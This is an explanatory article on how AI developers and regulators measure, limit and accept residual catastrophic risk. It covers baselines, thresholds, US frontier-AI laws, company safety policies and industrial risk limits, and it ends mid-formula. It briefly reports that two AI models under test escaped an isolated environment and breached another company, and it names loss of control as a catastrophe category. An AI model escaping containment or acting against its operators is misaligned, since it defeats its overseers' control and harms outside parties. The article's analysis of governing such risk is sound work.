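# How AI developers and regulators quantify and accept residual catastrophic risk

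## Residual risk and what it means to accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after every safeguard is in place. In discussions of advanced AI, the term usually refers to the risk of a catastrophe, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or a model acting outside its operators' control. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use filters, monitoring and access limits as safeguards, but all of these can fail. Anyone who trains or releases a frontier model therefore takes some chance of catastrophe, and there is a growing body of work on how to quantify that chance and who may take it.

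Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical limits on accidents for decades. The comparable effort in AI is recent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 AI developers signed safety commitments and 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement. More than two years later, the paper finds that the thresholds in use are still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", with little that an enforcer could measure.

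Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the models, run most of the tests and decide whether to go ahead. Outside evaluators test the models or check the developers' conclusions, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor. Regulators decide what developers must do and disclose, and in US aviation the regulator also sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The public, including people who never use the product, bears the risk.

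### Risk before and after safeguards

A risk, in safety engineering, has two parts: how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The US standards institute NIST uses both parts in its definition of AI risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper that proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, turns them into one quantity, the expected harm over a stated period. One takes each possible outcome ω, multiplies its probability p(ω) by its harm h(ω), and adds up the results:

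Risk = Σ p(ω) × h(ω)

Expected harm is a convenient measure, but it is the same for a certainty of one death as for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. People who work on catastrophes therefore tend to state how likely a harm of a given size is, rather than combining likelihood and severity into one number. *CENTRY* adds that a model's risk depends on the conditions in which people use it.

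In an invented example, a metal press with no safeguards would crush an operator's hand about once in ten years. This risk before any safeguard is called the inherent risk. The manufacturer narrows the opening so that a hand hardly fits, and the rate falls to once in 100 years. The factory then installs a light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it, and the rate falls to once in 1,000 years. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures, here 1 in 100 a year, from the residual risk after the user's measures, here 1 in 1,000.

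The last figure is above zero because sensors break and hurried operators tape over them. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards rank protective measures with such failures in mind, because a design change is likely to keep working, while guards can fail or be bypassed and some users ignore instructions. In AI, the closest equivalent to a design change is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and a filter on the model's answers is a guard. The parallel is loose because developers still have to show that removing the data reliably removes the corresponding ability.

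The comparison with machinery also fails once the buyer takes over the product. The factory's measures made the press safer, but a buyer of AI may make it less safe, especially if it is an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a case in which further training by users can weaken the developer's protections. The residual risk of such a model may therefore be higher a month after release than on the day it was released.

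Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose the new press, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring somebody each year, replaces an old one with a 2 in 1,000 chance. The new press's marginal risk is minus 1 in 1,000 a year if the baseline is the old press, and plus 1 in 1,000 if the baseline is no press at all. The operator's chance of losing a hand is the same whichever baseline is used.

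AI developers increasingly describe the risk of their models in marginal terms, as the risk a model adds to what already exists. This is often reasonable, since an open-weight model that only repeats what other cheap tools already offer adds little danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but measuring the increase in absolute terms. It points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Marginal risk is less useful where the danger is new. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk that would exist without language models, and there is no such baseline for a model that escapes human control. Residual risk can also be high even when marginal risk is low, if the baseline risk was already high.

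### Risk limits, capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A risk limit is the most residual risk that an organisation or a law allows, expressed as the likelihood of a given harm. Many sources call it a risk tolerance or a risk threshold. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills more than 50 people. To check a model against that limit, the developer would need to know roughly how many people will try to misuse the model, how much it will help them, how often the safeguards will stop them, and how many of the remaining attempts will kill more than 50 people, but hardly any of this information is on record.

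A capability threshold is much easier to check. It is an ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, and the developer can test for that ability directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own association, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold is even easier to check because it depends only on the amount of computation used to train the model, which the developer can find in its own records.

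The Forum's case for capability thresholds, the most common kind in developers' safety policies, rests on this difference in difficulty. Aviation regulators can set a limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history and no settled list of the ways things can go wrong. Computation is simple to count but only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms let a smaller model do what once took a larger one, so a compute threshold can miss dangerous small models and flag harmless large ones for testing. The Forum would use it only as a first filter. Capability falls between these extremes, and the Forum calls it "an effective compromise".

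The Forum speaks for companies that would have to meet any stricter standard, but its account of the missing data is hard to fault. The compromise, however, leaves out part of the risk. A capability test shows what a model can do when testers use it, but the risk also depends on who else gets the model and what they want to do with it. If one developer serves a hundred vetted laboratories and another publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, both models cross the same capability threshold but the risks are very different. Ziosi and colleagues argue that once a threshold is no longer tied to a concrete scenario of harm, it becomes hard to say how strong the safeguards should be.

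Capability thresholds also do not add up. One can sum the yearly chances of catastrophe from five models, at least roughly, and compare the total with a limit. Five statements that a model falls short of "meaningful uplift" yield no total at all. (Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using an AI system, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* singles out this phrase as one that identifies the right worry without giving anyone a quantity to enforce.)

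*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) starts from a tolerable level of expected harm from misuse and works backwards to the capability that would produce it. So far, this has yielded a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though important numbers are still uncertain. For biological weapons, the method lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, which are a key input. Each capability threshold in use today corresponds to some level of risk, but in most cases nobody has worked out what that level is.

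### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Evidence can show that a risk estimate is wrong, but accepting a risk is a decision. IADC's *Risk Acceptance*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, gives the international standards body ISO's definition, an "informed decision to take a particular risk". It also gives an oil and gas definition, in which a company or its stakeholders consider the residual risk and take the position that an activity should continue. Under the Council of Europe's definition, which Fraunhofer's *Risk Acceptance* records, one lives with a risk "in order to secure certain benefits". Two people who agree that a model carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to release it, and more testing would not settle the disagreement. They may value the benefits differently, or one of them may think that the company has no right to impose such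 a chance on strangers.

A developer that has taken every available measure may still be left with more risk than society will accept, as Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on robots that keep learning after their release. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft, and the falls that remain are rare and minor. The comparison only partly applies to catastrophic risk. A builder can make the worst fall harmless, but an event that kills more than 50 people is severe by definition, so the developer has to argue that it is unlikely enough and that something justifies taking the risk.

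Some employees of AI companies seem to doubt that safeguards will always reduce the risk enough. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying a report by Axios in November 2026, describes employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who fear that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. The report is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it is weak evidence about the models. It does show that a company can apply its safeguards without establishing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

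A company's decision to accept a risk is also separate from society's. The standards define a tolerable risk as acceptable "based on the current values of society" (Electropedia, *tolerable risk*, 2013). *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), which deals with defence systems, warns that a system can meet an engineer's acceptance criterion while society still rejects the risk.

A developer that releases a model without stating a number for its catastrophic risk still treats that risk as worth taking. The model carries some chance of catastrophe whether or not anyone has estimated it, and release exposes the public to that chance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about a company that promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. It recommends that the company state its present tolerance, since the company will "nonetheless"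 operate with one.

In ISO's terms, accepting a risk requires an informed decision, so a developer with no estimate has taken a risk without accepting it. That makes the developer's position worse, since the public faces the same danger and nobody with authority has looked at its size. A more serious objection to giving an estimate is that, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a single score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. That is a good reason to publish a range and the assumptions behind it. Withholding numbers is not neutral, because a developer that judges a risk acceptable in words alone still sets a threshold, but outsiders cannot see where it is.

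When OpenAI judges a model's protections sufficient, it accepts whatever risk they leave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by its own staff, and release to others) and says that at each the company judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". An internal advisory group may review the judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. In September 2026 OpenAI declined to accept the remaining risk and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation.

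Holding back a release removes only the risk from the release itself. That summer, according to the same CBS News report, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Someone had accepted the risk of running those tests, perhaps without thinking of it as accepting a risk.

### The order of the work

Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard cycle in which an organisation plans, identifies its risks, analyses them, compares the results with criteria it set at the start, and reduces the risks that don't meet those criteria. For catastrophic AI risk, the process has seven steps.

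1. Define the harm. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, tells the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors count a terrorist incident as major above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or above a billion dollars in damage. The definition also needs a period and, for marginal risk, a baseline.
2. Set the limit, as a likelihood of that harm over that period.
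3. Estimate the residual risk, with the safeguards as they really are.
4. Test the estimate against evidence that did not go into it, and ask people who did not make it to look for errors.
5. Budget the risk. A risk budget divides a limit for a period among the activities that use it up. Ten of the presses described above, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury a year, bring the factory to about 1 in 100; a factory with a limit of 1 in 200 can run five.
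6. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk, or else orders more safeguards, narrower access, a delay or a halt.
7. Revisit the decision when the facts change, and at set intervals even if they seem not to have changed.

The limit comes before the estimate because a developer that has spent a year on a model, and then learns that the model's risk is twice what it had in mind, will find arguments for a higher limit. Those arguments may even be right, but if the limit is already written down, the developer has to change it openly and present them to someone. The Frontier Model Forum says, more mildly, that decisions without thresholds fixed in advance may become ad hoc.

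Developers may have to repeat these steps. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the developer returns to its safeguards, and each new safeguard requires a new estimate. The work also continues after release, since ISO's definition of risk acceptance comes with a note that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the paper, aerospace engineers trust an engine because of decisions made throughout its development, including the final tests, and they keep the safety argument up to date until the engine goes out of service. An AI developer can do the same for a model it runs on its own servers, where it can still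 tighten a filter or withdraw access. After publishing the model's weights, it can still revise its risk estimate, but it cannot recall the copies.

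## Choosing the harm, the period and the baseline

Before setting a limit such as 1 in 5,000, a developer has to choose the harm the number refers to, the period it covers and the baseline for measuring the risk. Two developers that adopt the same number but choose differently can allow very different amounts of risk.

### The harm

Recent US laws on frontier AI share one definition of catastrophe. California's law, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces it, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without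 meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording and adds that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses this wording, without the addition about shares. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the same figures and adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It was still a bill in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

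This definition covers injuries and property damage as well as deaths, so shortening it to "50 deaths", as people often do, changes the risk estimate. Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would qualify, and so would a cyberattack that hurt nobody but destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The invented developer counts only events that kill more than 50 people, so it could keep to its limit while running a much larger risk of what California calls a catastrophe. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a thousand poisoners each killed one person with a model's help, the killings would presumably count as a thousand separate incidents under the law, none of them catastrophic.

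The laws also attach no probability to "foreseeable and material", so they define a harm without limiting how likely it can be. The figure of 50 looks like a judgement about where very serious harm begins rather than a calculation. An earlier version of the Californian bill started at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, starts at 100 or more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that thresholds in US bills range from 50 to 100 deaths, while the European Union also includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm.

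Researchers who survey experts tend to use "catastrophe" for far larger harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT-led survey, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe in California, but on the survey's scale it would be "substantial", the level for 1 to 99 casualties.

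The two definitions also weigh money against lives very differently. The US laws pair $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. The survey pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels might not be equivalent across types of harm, and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gives a high probability of "catastrophe" may therefore be thinking mainly of financial losses, in which case the answer is not comparable with a developer's limit on deaths.

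Human extinction is the extreme case. The same survey report cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Other industries have become safer by learning from accidents, which would be impossible after extinction.

These harms are nested. Every event that kills a million people also kills more than 50, so a limit on the probability of the smaller harm also limits the probability of the larger one. But that limit is loose, because a developer could meet a limit of 1 in 5,000 for more than 50 deaths even if almost all of that probability came from scenarios that kill everyone. A developer that cares about the difference needs additional, lower limits for larger events.

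### The period

Suppose the invented developer allows itself a 1 in 5,000 risk per year and makes eight releases a year. If it divides that limit equally among them, each release may carry a risk of 1 in 40,000.

For longer periods, or for several developers, one needs the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs. If each of n independent activities carries a probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

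which is very close to n × p as long as the product is small. Over ten years at its limit, the developer therefore runs a risk of about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Five developers that each use up the same limit together impose about 0.1% a year, or 1 in 1,000. If all five continue for ten years, the total is about 1%. A limit that looks strict for one company in one year looks much less strict for an industry over a decade.

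The unit matters as much as the number. The table below applies the same 1 in 5,000 to different units, for a developer with two training runs and eight releases a year. It counts the whole risk of each run or release once, in the year it starts.

| The limit is 1 in 5,000 per... | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| release | 1 in 625 | 1.6% |
| training run | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4% |
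| year | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% |
| ten-year programme | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02% |

A limit per release fits the way companies make decisions, since someone already has to approve each release. But the total permitted risk grows with the number of releases, so a developer that splits one large update into four small ones is allowed four times the risk, even if the final product is the same.

A limit per training run would also cover models that never reach the public. This matters because some dangers arise before release, as in the breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. But a developer can adapt the base model from a single run into many products with different users and safeguards, and a figure for the run has to cover all of them.

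A yearly limit makes it possible to compare AI with other hazards and to add up the risk from several developers, but it needs a rule for older models. If last year's eight releases are still in use alongside this year's eight, sixteen models share the limit, and each is allowed a risk of only 1 in 80,000 for the year. The developer can free up part of the limit by retiring old models, but open-weight models count towards it for as long as people keep copies.

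A limit on the total risk from a whole programme suits an irreversible harm such as extinction, because the chance that it ever happens matters more than the year in which it happens. But nobody knows how long the programme will last. A developer could also use up the allowance in the first year and then, if no catastrophe had occurred, argue for a new one.

Converting a long-term forecast into a yearly figure requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the danger stays constant. That assumption is weak for AI because both the models and their safeguards are changing quickly, so a developer can infer very little about next year's risk from a forecast for the century.

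Another assumption is that the developers' failures are independent. If all five developers use the same kind of filter, one new technique could defeat every filter at once. Because the failures would coincide, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be somewhat lower than the sum suggests, but a bad year could be far worse. The sum is still a useful upper limit on that chance, provided each developer's figure includes the ways its models might make other developers' models more dangerous.

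### The baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is measured against a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines that developers might use: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A new model may be much more dangerous than anything available in 2023 but hardly more dangerous than a model a rival released last month.

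The case for marginal risk is that it isolates the effect of a decision. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for free, a developer that withholds its model gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because researchers can't observe the frequency of catastrophes that have never happened. They can, however, give one group a model and another group only internet access, and compare how well they perform a task related to weapons.

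Other fields use similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In biosecurity, people sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus, though these laboratories face much stricter supervision than AI developers do.

The objection to using existing models as the baseline is that each developer can add a little to a total that the others have already raised. Suppose that all existing models together carry a catastrophic risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and that each of the next ten releases raises the total by 10%. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 10%, but after ten releases the total is about 2.6 in 1,000 a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this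 kind of exponential growth and rejects judging each open-weight release against the previous one. Ziosi and colleagues add that the total may rise undetected because developers use different baselines and the baselines keep changing.

This is a strong objection to a moving baseline, but it does little to weaken the case for measuring marginal risk. If every developer measured against the world of 2023, or a world without AI models, the tenth developer would have to report how far the total had risen. The US laws partly take this approach. They exclude information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion but also counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". It doesn't specify a source, so someone could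 read that phrase as letting each new open-weight model raise the baseline for the next.

Even a fixed baseline has to specify which AI systems it includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether to include the company's own existing systems or only those of competitors, and whether to include models that competitors are expected to release. Including future models is particularly dangerous, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

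Developers also have to compare their models with the baseline, because a claim of "low marginal risk" is unsupported without that comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### Company policies that refer to competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that the policies of at least six referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

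Anthropic's clause became broader. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Under the policy from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. Because the clause covers developers who are about to pass a threshold, its baseline includes competitors' future models.

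OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and must judge that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

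The other policies give less explanation. Under its policy, Google DeepMind may adjust the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score on risk tolerance because the company allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon refers to "existing tools", which may include other models. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

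These clauses have a sensible rationale, since strong safeguards are expensive and achieve less if an attacker can use another model. But a company relying on this argument has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards will leave the total risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and many of the competitor's safeguards may be secret.

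The last of these steps is the hardest to defend, because a second weakly protected model can add risk even if the first is just as capable. Attackers may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may combine two models with different strengths. The risk of harm from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control. A second such model could double that probability, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

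OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor sets a minimum for its own safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. The promise also does little to account for how many people are exposed. If a company with many more users than its competitor lowers its safeguards most of the way to that competitor's level, it can add a great deal of risk while still having the better safeguards. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had caused more deaths.

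A developer can avoid the problem by using the two measures for different purposes. Marginal risk against a fixed baseline is useful for choosing between options, such as open release and restricted access. The limit should apply to the developer's whole contribution to the risk, whatever its competitors do.

### When an AI system is one cause among several

A terrorist attack that involves an AI model also has other causes, including the attackers, their suppliers and perhaps other companies' models. The invented developer's limit applies to "contributing to" an event, so the result depends on what counts as a contribution.

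Suppose that each year there is a 3 in 5,000 chance that terrorists will kill more than 50 people with a weapon they designed using three companies' models, any one of which would have been enough. One method counts the attack towards a company's risk only if it would not have happened without that company's model. The other two models would have been enough, so each company counts a risk of zero. Dividing the risk equally gives each company 1 in 5,000, which is the invented developer's limit. If each company counts the whole risk, each has a risk of 3 in 5,000 and is over the limit.

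Meta's test of whether a scenario would occur without "this particular model" is close to the first method. Its flaw is that all three companies can pass while the attack remains just as likely. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each one liable for failing to protect its workers.

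The US laws are closer to counting the whole event for each contributor, because their test is whether the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm. The word "materially" presumably excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's emails, but California's list of definitions doesn't define it. The separate Illinois bill covers harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, which is arguably narrower, since a model can help with an attack without enabling it.

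Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%. One in three successful attacks then happens because of the model, but the model may have contributed materially to all three. If it did, counting only the additional attacks gives a figure one-third as large as counting every attack in which the model helped. Both figures are useful, as long as the developer states which one it is using.

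For a limit on a single developer, counting the whole event is the safer method, because no company can reduce its figure by pointing to the others. But a regulator who adds up the companies' figures will count shared events more than once. In the example with three models, their reports would total 9 in 5,000 for an attack with a probability of 3 in 5,000. For the same reason, the 0.1% a year from five developers is an upper limit, and the true figure is lower if they contribute to some of the same events.

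Responsibility also depends on more than causation. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor is responsible for a harm. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Under this definition, a developer that could easily have blocked an attack bears responsibility for it even if the attackers had other help. The experts in their survey assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable.

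## Setting a limit on the risk

Once a developer has chosen the harm, the period and the baseline, it still has to set a numerical limit. It can adapt one from an industry that already limits how often accidents may kill people, or it can estimate how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. These methods give very different results. For human extinction, a limit extended from one used for British industrial plants is less than 1 in 100 billion a year, while models that weigh the benefits can justify one-off risks of 2%, 30% or 97%.

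### Limits in other industries

Regulators state their limits in different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the figures for US aircraft and UK nuclear plants, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online list of safety standards, gives the figures for US reactors and dams. The last row of the table comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains which risks it will tolerate.

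| Activity | Limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear plants | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |
| US reactors | 1 in 10,000 a year | Damage to the reactor core |
| US reactors | 1 in 100,000 a year | A large release of radioactivity |
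| US reactors | 0.1% of the background risk | Early death or cancer caused by the plant |
| US dams | No single figure: the limit falls as the number of deaths rises | Deaths from a dam failure |
| UK industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more people |

A limit of one in a billion is less strict than it looks, because it applies to every hour that every aircraft flies. If airlines fly a total of 50 million hours a year, a failure at exactly that rate would happen about once every 20 years. Regulators in the same industry also set different limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for a large release of radioactivity in France and Russia, a hundred times stricter than the US figure. The US figures rest on 1980s estimates of background risk that nobody has updated.

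The UK nuclear limit caps the risk to each member of the public individually. HSE uses the same two figures for industrial risks in general, though the upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. Such a limit gives little protection against catastrophes. If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance of the event, so a developer could impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year without exceeding the limit. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an average of 800,000 deaths a year. HSE recognises that a risk can be low for each individual and still unacceptable in total, and has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once.

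### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, a company that meets a limit still has a duty to reduce the risk further. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and a risk in the bottom region needs little further attention. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, provided the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means the company must adopt any further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the harm the safeguard prevents.

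In 2001, HSE's benchmark for this comparison was about £1 million per death prevented. Suppose the invented developer is exactly at its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, a typical event would kill 60 people, and a better filter would halve the risk. The filter would prevent an average of 0.006 deaths a year, worth £6,000 a year. Even if "grossly" means ten times as much, the developer could refuse to spend more than £60,000 a year on it. But if the event would kill a million people, the same filter would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year, and the developer might have to spend up to £1 billion a year.

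How much ALARP requires therefore depends mostly on the largest and rarest events, which are also the hardest to estimate. HSE supplements the calculation by expecting companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates, putting a higher value on preventing deaths that people particularly dread, and asking for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm could be irreversible. AI developers have far fewer established practices to follow than chemical companies, so they must rely more on uncertain estimates.

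### The F-N line and the figure of 1 in 5,000

An F-N line is a limit that becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises. For each number of deaths N, it gives F, the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's criterion is one point on such a line. It treats accidents that kill 50 or more people as intolerable if their frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented developer's limit is almost exactly this frequency.

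The criterion goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live near several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE based its criteria on that judgement. The figure of 1 in 5,000 therefore reflects what a government was prepared to accept in one place, where it knew what the industry did and who lived nearby, rather than a general theory of acceptable risk.

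This limit is hard to transfer to AI. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The limit also applies separately to each site, pipeline or railway line, so a company with ten sites has ten allowances. An AI model with users worldwide has no obvious equivalent of a site.

HSE is also stricter about new housing near a dangerous plant than about existing housing, because refusing planning permission is cheaper than making changes once people live there. It advises against most new housing where a resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of its usual upper limit for the public. Holding back an unreleased AI model is likewise cheaper than making changes after release, which is a reason for a developer to choose a limit below 1 in 5,000.

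The criterion has limited force even in the chemical industry. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents are possible, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when societal risk, the risk of many deaths at once, is the only concern. Operators should take inexpensive measures voluntarily, and may achieve larger reductions when they replace old plant.

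To extend HSE's criterion to larger accidents, one has to choose a slope for the line. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a line of slope −a through HSE's point has the formula

F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ

| Deaths (N or more) | Yearly limit with slope −1 | Yearly limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
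| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 quintillion |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills a million people must be 20,000 times rarer than one that kills 50, because it kills 20,000 times as many. The number of deaths multiplied by the frequency is therefore 0.01 a year everywhere on the line. This treats a thousand deaths as equally bad whether they happen in one accident or in a thousand. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams use this slope, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, and the argument for it is that every life counts equally.

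With a slope of −2, an accident that kills a million people must be 400 million times rarer than one that kills 50. This suits people who think that a disaster is worse than the sum of its deaths, perhaps because it can also destroy the institutions that survivors need to recover. HSE prescribes no slope in its criterion, but it gives extra weight to consequences such as a major explosion in a built-up area or harm to future generations. A regulator who follows the steeper slope may prevent fewer deaths overall. The limit then allows 20,000 times as many deaths a year, on average, from accidents that kill 50 people as from accidents that kill a million.

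Either slope would set lower limits for larger events, which the invented developer's single figure does not do. But no developer could test a model thoroughly enough to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 100 million, let alone 1 in 2 trillion. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that lead companies to produce "fake low probabilities", and argues for ALARP and a great deal of caution instead. For the largest harms, an F-N line is mainly useful as a reason not to proceed while there is still a credible way for the harm to happen.

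### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

An F-N line leaves out the benefits of the activity. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) includes them by imagining a society that has to decide how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone.

In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by g = 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of ending humanity. After T years, the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT), and if they are, their consumption c is e^(gT) times today's. Society chooses the T that gives the highest value of

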